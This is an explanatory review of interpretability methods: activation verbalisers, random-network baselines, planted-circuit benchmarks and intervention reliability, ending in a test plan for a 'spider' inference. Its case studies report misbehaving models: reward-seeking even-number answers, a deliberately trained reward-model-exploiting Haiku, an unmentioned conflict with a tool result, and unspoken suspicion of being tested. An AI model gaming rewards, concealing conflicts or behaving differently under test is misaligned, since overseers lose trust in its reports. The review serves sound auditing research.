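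Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, tried to build this distinction into the training. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 split a model's written reasoning in two and write a question about the second part. The question was supposed to be hard to answer from the text of the first part, but the activations from that part might plausibly contain the answer. Replacing the LatentQA questions with these raised the oracle's benchmark score from 0.244 to 0.310, where 0 is chance. The researchers suspect that the older questions encouraged guessing, because the activations often didn't contain the answers.

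They also asked the original oracle why a model was about to backtrack in its reasoning. With activations from the last 50 tokens, the oracle scored 2.10 out of 5, which beat the appropriate baseline, Qwen3-8B reading the full text. With only the final activation, it scored 1.26. Fifty activations contain more of the subject model's reasoning, but they also give the oracle more premises to reason from.

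### What reconstruction guarantees

A high FVE means that the reconstructor can recover much of what distinguishes one activation from another using only the description, but some statements in the description may still be false of the activation. If an activation contains "spins" and "webs" but not the conclusion "spider", the verbaliser can still write "spider", and the reconstructor can learn that this word goes with activations about spinning and webs. The reconstruction then succeeds even though the description states a conclusion that the activation doesn't contain.

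Training discourages this only if the reconstructor has to tell activations with a worked-out "spider" from those without one, and the incentive may be weak. If the worked-out "spider" accounts for 2% of the variance in the activations, descriptions that never revealed whether it was present would lower FVE by at most 0.02, and the autoencoder already falls 0.2 to 0.4 short of a perfect score. The intermediate could also be in the part of the activation that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct. The J-lens experiments showed that a small part of an activation can matter a great deal.

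The initial summaries may add to the problem. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Opus 4.5 a passage and asked it to describe what a language model must be "thinking about" at the end. The verbaliser therefore first learns to write Opus 4.5's inferences from the text, whether or not the subject model has made them. They acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases.

They speculate that a verbaliser is less able to add its own inferences when it sees only one activation rather than the whole text. That is plausible for long documents, which don't fit into a 500-token description. But the spider question has only about eleven tokens, and its last activation could easily contain all the clues. They also say the most worrying possibility for the method is that the verbaliser makes inferences beyond what is in the activation.

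### Inventions

The researchers used Claude Haiku 4.5 to check the descriptions' claims about the input text. It rated a substantial share as false, and that share stayed roughly the same during training. Claims about broad themes were more reliable than those about specific details, and claims that recurred at neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. Deleting true claims also hurt reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but this effect was too noisy to show whether an individual claim was true.

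For example, one description of a text about Korean historical records mentioned the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, the annals of the Joseon dynasty, which don't appear in the text. The subject may have represented the annals while processing the text, or the verbaliser may have added them because they fit the theme. Comparing the description with the text can't show which happened. It would also count a correctly reported "spider" as an invention, because the word isn't in the prompt.

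Repetition has a similar weakness, because neighbouring activations often contain the same premises and a verbaliser could draw the same conclusion from each. Bauer and colleagues recommend sampling several answers from an oracle and keeping those that agree. On the secret-word task, requiring at least eight of ten samples to agree raised accuracy from 46.6% to 94.3%, but only 19.4% of cases met that threshold. Requiring agreement filters out random guesses well, but the samples can also agree on an inference that the oracle made itself.

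### Checks on the subject model

The autoencoder paper supports its main case studies with other methods, but only some of these intervene on the subject model:

| What the descriptions suggested | How the team checked it | Intervention on the subject's activations? |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 plans to rhyme with "rabbit" | steering with an edited description | yes |
| it chooses even numbers because they earn a reward | steering with an edited description | yes |
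| it takes an English-speaking user for a Russian speaker | a changed prompt and a search of the training data | no |
| it reports an answer worked out before it called a tool | an attribution graph | no |
| it suspects that it is in a test | steering, more realistic prompts and a comparison with ordinary use | only the steering |

For the rhyme, the team changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description and made matching edits throughout. The reconstructor turned both versions into activations, and the team added the difference between them to Opus 4.6's activation at the line break. When they scaled the difference up enough, "rabbit" disappeared, and the most common endings were "mouse" and "house". The steering worked only about half the time, and some endings were garbled.

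This shows that the activation at the line break can control the rhyme. It is weaker evidence that the original activation contained "rabbit", because adding "mouse" might change the rhyme even if the model had not already planned one. Replacing the whole activation with the edited reconstruction had no effect on Opus 4.6, but on Haiku 3.5 it consistently produced "mouse" when the autoencoder read the layer where earlier research had located the planning.

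In the reward experiment, the user asked for an odd number, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones, and Opus 4.6 nearly always gave an even number. The team changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description of one token in the formula and steered the model with the difference vector. The model then gave odd numbers more often than with a random vector. Because the edit didn't name the desired answer, this avoids the concern that steering simply promotes a word, and is better evidence of an intermediate that affects a later choice. But the behaviour depended on small details of the prompt, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

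The Russian case is persuasive for a different reason. An early version of Opus 4.6 answered an English message in Russian, and the descriptions mentioned Russian before the word "vodka" appeared in the prompt. The model still answered in Russian when the team changed "vodka" to "champagne". A sensible reader would have had little reason to infer that the user was Russian, so the verbaliser is less likely to have reached that conclusion by itself. The team later found faulty training examples that paired translated prompts with replies in the original language. However, the verbaliser starts as a copy of a Claude model, so it might share the subject's mistake.

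In the tool experiment, the correct answer to an arithmetic problem was 491, but the researchers rigged the tool to return 492. Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The verbaliser's descriptions suggested that the model had calculated the answer in advance, and an attribution graph showed features for numbers ending in 91 before the tool call. The graph is independent of the verbaliser, but the paper reports no intervention to test whether removing the early answer would change the final one.

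#### Suspecting a test

On 10 of 16 evaluations, the verbaliser's descriptions indicated that Opus 4.6 suspected a test in more than 5% of transcripts. In seven of those ten, Opus 4.6 never wrote that it suspected one. The rate was 4% for ordinary coding sessions, and both flagged sessions were conversations about designing evaluations. Making prompts more realistic generally lowered the rate. But a verbaliser that recognised a test from traces of the prompt would also do so less often when prompts were more realistic, so these comparisons don't show that Opus 4.6 recognised it.

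The steering experiment is more informative. Adding a direction for being tested increased mentions of testing in the verbaliser's descriptions, and subtracting it reduced them, even on question sets where the subject model never wrote about being tested, so the verbaliser does respond to changes in the activations. But the researchers added the direction at every layer, including the one the verbaliser reads, so the verbaliser may have detected the added vector directly. The result doesn't show that the subject model had already inferred, before the intervention, that it was being tested.

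#### An audit with a knowledgeable verbaliser

The team also had an AI agent audit a version of Haiku 3.5 trained to exploit supposed flaws in the reward models used to train language models. The Haiku model had learned about these flaws from synthetic documents, including some about a fictitious Oxford study. With an autoencoder, the agent could identify this root cause without access to the training data. Sparse autoencoders trained on the same generic text as that autoencoder didn't reliably help.

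The natural language autoencoder started as a copy of the altered Haiku, so its weights already contained knowledge of the fictitious study. A test of inference has to distinguish what came from those weights from what came from Haiku's activations, though the difference may not matter to an auditor. The activations do seem to have contributed, because the output of an autoencoder for a later layer mentioned individual biases but not the reward-model explanation.

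### Separating the verbaliser from the subject

A good test would use cases where the subject makes a mistake that the verbaliser wouldn't. Suppose researchers fine-tune the subject on the false claim that ants spin webs, and leave the verbaliser unchanged. If the subject then answers "six" to the spider question, a faithful description should mention an ant, but a verbaliser that solves the riddle itself would write "spider". Li and colleagues propose a general version of this test, which takes inputs that the two models answer differently and checks whether the subject's activations change the verbaliser's answer.

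Researchers could remove "spider" from an activation while leaving "spins" and "webs" readable, then check whether the verbaliser still writes "spider". They could also replace "spider" with "ant" and compare the verbaliser's description with the subject's new answer. If the description changes to "ant" and the answer to "six", the verbaliser is reading a value that the subject can use. They would still need evidence from the earlier layers to show that the subject originally computed "spider".

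Withholding the prompt from the verbaliser is necessary but not sufficient, because the verbaliser may still recover the prompt from the activations. It also needs to be tested on activations that contain the premises but come from before the subject model could have combined them. If it writes "spider" there too, its later reports of "spider" are weak evidence of inference. Activation Oracles can read several layers, but a natural language autoencoder reads only one, so this test would require training a second autoencoder for the earlier layer.

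For now, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest using the descriptions to generate hypotheses for other methods to test. The autoencoder writes about 500 tokens for each activation it reads, so they also consider it infeasible to run on every token while a production model trains by reinforcement learning. In December 2026, Lindsey wrote that it is more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy techniques that inspect activations directly because models' outputs and written reasoning may come to reveal less.

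## How can the measuring methods be checked?

Nobody knows the algorithm a large language model uses to get from "spins webs" to "eight", so researchers have no known answer against which to check a probe, a lens or a swap. Any of these methods can give a wrong account of the algorithm without an obvious sign of error. Researchers therefore test their methods on other networks, such as untrained networks with nothing to find, networks with a planted algorithm, and small networks trained on tasks with a known formula. On ordinary models, they score a method by how well it predicts the results of new interventions.

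### Networks with nothing to find

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found brain regions that seemed to respond to the emotions. The standard analysis of the time made many comparisons without correcting for their number, so some were positive by chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) collects similar artefacts from neural networks. In its simplest example, researchers ran 300 sentences from film reviews through a copy of BERT with random weights. Some patterns in the activations correlated significantly with the reviewer's opinion at the usual 5% level, and a probe predicted the opinion better than chance.

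Correcting for the number of comparisons gets rid of the correlations. The probe's success is harder to dismiss, because random layers keep most words distinguishable and a word like "dull" gives the opinion away. The mistake is to compare the probe with guessing. The paper compares it with probes on B random copies of the network instead:

p = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as well) / (B + 1)

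With 100 copies, the smallest possible p is 1/101, or about 0.01. Twenty copies are enough to get below 0.05.

On sentiment, probes at every layer of the trained BERT did much better than guessing, but none differed significantly from probes on the random copies. On parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers differed significantly. To check probes for the latitude and longitude of places, researchers randomised the layers of Pythia-160M but kept its trained token embeddings. A probe on the embeddings alone had an R² of about 0.45. This fell to 0.38 by the last random layer but rose slightly through the trained layers. The trained layers therefore add some geographic information, but much of what the probe reads is already in the token embeddings of the place names.

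Researchers can test other claims with other random baselines, such as resetting a single block, shuffling the labels or using a half-trained checkpoint. The paper also suggests rotating the activations at random. This would test a claim about individual neurons but is useless for an ordinary linear probe, which can rotate its weights to match and get the same score. Passing any of these tests shows only that a score exceeds one particular baseline, not that later layers use the information.

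#### Explanations as estimates

More broadly, the paper proposes treating an explanation as a statistical estimate. The explanation is a simplified model of the network, and its error is the average gap between its predictions and the network's behaviour over a stated set of questions. Probe accuracy and the accuracy of interchange interventions both fit this description. Researchers should report how uncertain the estimate is and whether other explanations fit equally well.

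The paper gives a small example with two pathways, which also applies to the spider sentence. Suppose a network answers "eight" if either of two components fires. One fires when the network has identified a spider, and the other is a shortcut that fires on "webs" and "legs". Both fire on spider questions and on nothing else. Three explanations reproduce every ordinary answer: the network needs only the spider component, it needs only the shortcut, or it has both. Preferring the smallest explanation doesn't identify the right one, because the first two are equally small.

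Switching on the spider component during a question about dogs makes the network answer "eight", which rules out the explanation that contains only the shortcut. Switching on the shortcut rules out the explanation that contains only the spider component. More data of the original kind would never have separated the two explanations. According to the paper, nobody knows in advance which interventions will separate the candidate explanations in a large network.

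### Networks with a planted algorithm

*Tracr* (2023) introduced a compiler that turns human-readable code into the weights of a transformer. Because researchers write the code, they know what the transformer computes and can check a measuring method's results against it. But compiled weights don't look much like learned ones. The paper lists expressivity, efficiency and realism among the tool's limits, and says that Tracr will probably never compile a full language model.

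*InterpBench* (2024) trains transformers to implement Tracr's algorithms instead of using the compiled weights directly, which makes the models more like real networks. Its 86 models have known circuits, so researchers can measure how many of the true components a method finds. ACDC, an automated method for finding circuits, did substantially better than two versions of subnetwork probing. Its results were statistically indistinguishable from those of edge attribution patching with integrated gradients, which uses gradients to estimate the effect of patching each connection.

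These models are very small and each has a single algorithm, whereas a language model runs many at once in the same activations. *InterpBench* therefore describes itself as a minimum standard, arguing that a method that can't find the circuit in these small models won't give faithful results on leading models.

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) cast some doubt on that in *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark. They trained a model with a known circuit for completing sentences like the one about Mary and John, and ran the same methods on it and on GPT-2 Small. For the known circuit, the score is the chance that a method ranks a true connection above a false one. For GPT-2 Small, the score is how much the behaviour of the circuits a method finds differs from the whole model's, so lower is better.

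| Method | Planted circuit (higher is better) | GPT-2 Small (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Patching each connection in turn | 0.28 | 0.02 |
| Attribution patching, gradients averaged over inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 |
| Information flow routes, which compare vectors without intervening | 0.71 | 0.42 |
| Random choice | 0.44 | 0.75 |

Patching each connection did worse than random on the planted circuit and best on GPT-2. Two methods that tied on the planted circuit scored very differently on GPT-2. Some of this may be because patching takes so much compute that the team had to use fewer examples. The two scores also measure different things, since a circuit can reproduce a model's behaviour without containing the right connections. Either way, a good result on a planted circuit doesn't reliably predict how a method will do on a learned one, and even a bad result needs interpreting.

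### Tasks with a known formula

Researchers can train a network in the usual way, without planting anything in it, on a task whose answer has a formula. The formula gives them intermediate values to look for, though the network may not compute those values.

Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, trained 10-layer transformers to convert numbers to other bases, one digit at a time. The prompt gives a number N, a base B and a position D, and the answer is

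digit = floor(N / B^D) mod B

For N = 500, B = 7 and D = 1, the steps are 7¹ = 7, then 500/7 ≈ 71.4, which rounds down to 71, then 71 mod 7 = 1. In base 7, 500 is 1313, and position 1 is the second digit from the right. Three networks trained from different random starts averaged 99.83% accuracy on combinations of numbers and bases left out of training.

Linear probes seemed to find the whole calculation in the trained networks, but they also did well on the same networks before training, in some cases nearly as well. At the token for D, probes on the trained networks predicted B^D with an R² of 1.00 at the start of the stack and the quotient N/B^D with 0.96 at layer 2. They predicted the answer with 0.94 near the end, where the network writes its output. A linear model given the raw values of N, B and D reached only 0.25, 0.50 and 0.33 on these three quantities. For the quotient, training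 closed at most about a third of the gap between the untrained score and a perfect one.

To test whether the output positions used the quotient, Darade and Thorat took the vectors those positions read by attention from the token for D and replaced them with the corresponding vectors from another prompt. If the output positions were using the quotient from that token, a prompt with a different N should have changed the answer. Prompts with a different N or a different B never changed it. When only D differed, the answer switched to the other prompt's in 99.84% of cases. The output positions therefore took only the digit position from that token, although the quotient was also readable there.

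A search for the smallest set of connections that could do the task gave a similar result. N, B and D reached the output mostly by separate routes. The reduced networks kept about a fifth of the candidate connections and still got 93.4% right.

This is one of the clearest demonstrations that an accurate probe can suggest the wrong algorithm, though the training method made that result more likely. Darade and Thorat shuffled the order of N, B and D in training. D came last in only two of the six orders, so the networks had little reason to rely on its token for the quotient. A network trained on one fixed order might have used that token differently. They also did not determine how the output positions combine the three values, so the networks may still calculate a quotient there.

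### Ordinary models and hidden tests

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark also scores methods on ordinary models with up to 8 billion parameters. Researchers can develop a method on public data, but the ranking uses a private test set. For the Mary and John task, the private set includes names and objects that aren't in the public data, which makes it harder for a method to succeed by memorising.

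One half of the benchmark tests methods for finding circuits. Mueller and colleagues keep only the connections that a method ranks highest and replace the others with their values from a contrasting prompt. They repeat this for many circuit sizes and measure how far the model's preference for the right answer differs from the intact model's. Lower scores are better. The best methods were versions of attribution patching, which scored 0.00 to 0.22 depending on the model and task, compared with about 0.7 for random circuits.

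The other half is closer to the question of inference, because the methods have to locate a variable from a hypothesised algorithm inside the model. One such variable is the carry in addition. The researcher gives the model 17 + 25 and replaces what the method identified as the carry with its value from 30 + 47, where nothing is carried. If the model adds the way children learn to, and the method has found the carry, the answer should change from 42 to 32. The table gives the percentage of swaps that produced the predicted answer in Llama 3.1 8B, averaged over layers, with the best layer in brackets.

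| Where the method looks | Carried one | Country of a city | Position of the right option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directions learned by Distributed Alignment Search (DAS) | 54 (65) | 58 (64) | 77 (91) |
| Selected neurons of the activation | 47 (58) | 53 (59) | 66 (73) |
| Selected sparse-autoencoder features | 38 (55) | 50 (57) | 58 (65) |
| The whole activation | 35 (45) | 47 (53) | 46 (68) |

DAS usually performed best, and sparse-autoencoder features did no better than neurons, which here means single entries of the activation, not the MLP neurons that Goodfire studied. Every method had trouble with the carry. Mueller and colleagues describe faint signs of success in Llama and report chance-level results for Gemma 2 2B. They suggest that the models may have no carry variable, or may hold it in a nonlinear form.

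Some evidence favours the first suggestion. Attribution graphs showed that Claude 3.5 Haiku adds by working out the last digit and the approximate size of the sum in parallel. If Llama does something similar, a method that finds no carry is right, but it would score lower on the benchmark than a more flexible method that constructs the carry itself. Hiding the test prompts protects against memorising, but it would not fix this error, which would come from a wrong hypothesis about how Llama adds.

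Arora and colleagues found a related problem with DAS in 2024. Across 29 grammar tasks on the largest Pythia model they tested, swapping along a single DAS direction shifted the log odds towards the predicted word by 9.95, compared with 3.42 for a linear probe's direction. They then adjusted for each method's ability to make the model produce arbitrary pairings, an idea they took from control tasks for probes. After the adjustment, DAS scored 2.48 and the probe scored 3.79. Much of the advantage of DAS seems to come from its ability to impose a behaviour on the model.

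The same worry applies to later entries. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports that one team added nonlinear functions to DAS and raised the average score for a city's country from 58 to 70 on Llama. The team tried only one version of the method on the carry, and it scored 53, no better than before. Arad and colleagues warn that an expressive method may learn the variable itself, and they ask for more controls. But a much simpler nonlinear version did equally well on cities, so expressive power probably doesn't explain the gain there.

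### Did the intervention change the right thing?

A swap or deletion is only informative if it changes what the researcher meant to change and little else. In *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) measure these two conditions separately, as completeness (how fully the intervention transforms the target property) and selectivity (how well it preserves other properties). They train a second set of probes on separate data and use them to read the activation before and after the intervention.

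Take "The boy with the keys ___ the door", where BERT has to choose "locks" or "lock". The right choice depends on the subject, "boy". Suppose an intervention is meant to make the subject plural without affecting "keys". For a property with two values, the scores are

completeness = 1 − |probability of the intended value − 1|

selectivity = 1 − |change in the other property's probability| / largest possible change

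Say the probe puts the probability of a plural subject at 0.9 after the intervention. Completeness is then 0.9. Meanwhile, the probability that the nearby noun is plural has fallen from 0.8 to 0.5. It could have fallen by 0.8 at most, so selectivity is 1 − 0.3/0.8 = 0.625. Canby and colleagues combine the two with a harmonic mean, which they call reliability:

2 × 0.9 × 0.625 / (0.9 + 0.625) ≈ 0.74

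An intervention that does nothing is perfectly selective, but its completeness is 0 and so is its reliability.

In BERT's last layer, the best settings of four methods gave these scores:

| Method | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep: moves the activation to the other value, linearly | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM: moves it to the other value, using a nonlinear probe | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
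| INLP: erases the property, linearly | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE: erases the property, linearly | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

No method was best at every depth. The nonlinear methods were more reliable in layers 1 to 9, and AlterRep was more reliable in layers 10 to 12. INLP, the erasure procedure from amnesic probing, uses the same classifiers as AlterRep, so the difference between them comes from whether they erase the property or change its value. Canby and colleagues point out that a plural subject corresponds to a real sentence ("The boys with the keys"), while no English sentence has a subject without grammatical number. Erasure therefore produces activations unlike any that the checking probes were trained on, and probe error may account for some of its low score. Still, the result is a good reason to prefer replacing "spider" with "ant" to deleting it.

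*Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) has since used the same scores on Llama 3 8B and Pythia-70M, and reports perfect completeness for its own method. But completeness is measured with a probe, and probes can read a copy of the information that the model ignores. An intervention that rewrote only that copy would score as complete without affecting the model's answer. The scores therefore need to be accompanied by a change in behaviour, as they were for AlterRep, which reversed nearly all of BERT's choices between verb forms.

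#### Concepts that occur together

Selectivity is hardest to achieve when two concepts usually appear together, as spiders and webs do. In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) studied this with about 380,000 artificial sentences labelled for voice, tense, sentiment and subject area. They could control how often any two labels occurred together, for example by giving most of the science sentences a positive tone.

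Probes identified the concepts better than sparse autoencoders until the correlation reached about 0.9, although the probes' scores began to fall once it passed 0.5. The autoencoders' features also looked well separated, since most responded to a single concept, but it usually took about ten features to capture one concept fully.

Steering separated the concepts much less cleanly. The team increased the feature most correlated with each concept and used final-layer probes to see which concepts changed. They divided the effect on the intended concept by the sum of the effects on the others. For standard autoencoders on Pythia-70M, this score averaged about 0.3, so the side effects added up to roughly three times the intended effect. The sum covers seven to nine other values, so each side effect was usually smaller than the intended one. The best architecture on that model averaged 0.84.

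Steering two features at once had almost exactly the sum of their separate effects (R² of at least 0.98), so the features didn't interfere with each other. But two features can act independently while each of them changes both concepts. Showing only that "spider" and "web" features don't interact therefore doesn't show much about whether either concept can be changed alone.

The team measured side effects with each feature set to five times its highest normal value, and gentler steering might be more selective. But clean correlations didn't predict clean interventions, and the same could be true in any test of inference. The researcher should therefore measure side effects directly and include prompts about spiders without webs and webs without spiders.

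### What to decide before the experiment

There are so many methods, layers and settings to choose from that a determined researcher can usually find a combination that appears to work. *From Correlation to Cause* (Munigety, 2026) proposes five stages to guard against this: writing down the hypotheses, finding candidate features, testing them by intervention, testing them again under changed conditions, and only then using them as monitors.

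Munigety tried the procedure on GPT-2 Small and the Mary and John task. Some features responded strongly to particular names, but the model still got 98% of prompts right after Munigety deleted fifteen of them at once. When the prompts changed, many features fired as before but had less effect on the answer. A robustness test should therefore repeat the intervention as well as the probe. A hypothesis written in advance can also easily be untestable. One of Munigety's allowed for the features being necessary, merely contributing, or having no effect, so no result could have refuted it.

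Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, focuses on the control. Models answered multiple-choice questions after reading that an expert had picked a particular wrong option. This made three models choose that option 64 to 68 percentage points more often, but their explanations rarely mentioned the expert. This leaves open whether the computation behind the explanations still used the expert's choice.

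In the most promising case, a direction for the expert's choice had an R² of 0.95. Editing along it changed the model's output more than editing along a random direction of matched geometry did, in all three runs. Many studies would have stopped there. Eftekharizadeh then fitted another direction by the same procedure with the labels scrambled, so that it could carry no information about which option the expert had chosen. It reproduced 61% to 76% of the effect. The proposed measure of evidence is what remains:

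specific effect = effect of the real direction − effect of the scrambled one

The size of each edit also needs checking. Two directions of the same length can still produce edits of different sizes, because the size of a deletion also depends on how far the activation extends along each direction. Eftekharizadeh reports that a fourth model passed the scrambled-label test on one measure, but cautions that its real and scrambled edits differed in size. Under the standard, a failed test supports only the verdict "not established", because the model might use the information by a route that nobody tested.

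### A test plan for the spider

These lessons fit together in a plan for one inference. The hypothesis has to name a place, or no result could count against it: *at the last token of the question, in a given middle layer, a small set of directions holds the animal, and later layers look up whichever property the question requests.*

The prompts cover several dozen animals, with at least two descriptions of each and questions about legs and wings. The researcher keeps only the questions that the model answers correctly without writing out its reasoning, and sets aside a third of the animals for the final test.

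DAS finds the directions using prompts that *name* the animal, such as "The number of legs on a bee is". These prompts require no inference, so DAS can't have fitted the directions to turn a description into an animal. The researcher uses the same prompts to choose the layer and the number of directions, then keeps both fixed.

As a positive control, swaps between named animals from the reserved third should give the predicted answer at least 80% of the time. If they don't, the method can't detect the animal even when the prompt names it, and the experiment ends inconclusively.

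**The main swap.** Now the prompts only describe the animals. In one version, the model is asked for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs (eight), and the researcher inserts the contents of the directions from a question about the wings of the insect that makes honey (four). A second version exchanges the two properties. Between them, they separate the rival explanations:

| What the directions hold | Legs of the web-spinner | Wings of the web-spinner |
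|---|---|---|
| The animal, whose properties later layers look up | 6 | 4 |
| An animal tied to its number of legs | 6 | 6 |
| The finished answer | 4 | 6 |
| The requested property | 0 | 8 |
| Nothing the model uses | 8 | 0 |

A pair of animals is worth testing only if the five rows differ for that pair. A dog and a cat would be useless, because both have four legs and no wings.

Another possible explanation, not listed in the table, is that the place holds only the description "makes honey", and later layers work out the animal. That would also give 6 and 4. The fitting step addresses this possibility, because directions fitted to named animals should transfer "bee" only if the model already represents the described insect in the same form as a named one.

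As negative controls, the researcher repeats the whole procedure with the animals' labels scrambled and on an early checkpoint of the model that can't yet answer the questions. Another control swaps between two descriptions of a spider, which should leave the answer at eight. The researcher also uses separate probes to check that the swap hasn't altered the requested property, and records the size of every edit.

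Suppose 130 of 200 reserved pairs give the predicted answer, compared with 20 of 200 for the scrambled version. The specific effect is 65% − 10% = 55 percentage points, with a standard error of about 4 points if the pairs are independent. The pairs aren't fully independent because the same animals recur, so the researcher should calculate the uncertainty by resampling animals instead of pairs. The effect should also hold when the questions are reworded. A result like this would support the two-step route for about half of the pairs and leave the others unexplained.

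The hypothesis fails if the positive control works but swaps between described animals give the predicted answers no more often than the scrambled version does. It also fails if the answers are reliably 6 and 6, because the model would then be using the animal without looking up the property. An unchanged answer could still mean that a second copy of "spider" survives at another token, so the plan should repeat the swap at every position from "webs" onwards. If the answers still stay at 8 and 0, the researcher can reject the hypothesis for this layer and these directions, and must record as not established the wider claim that the model infers the spider somewhere.
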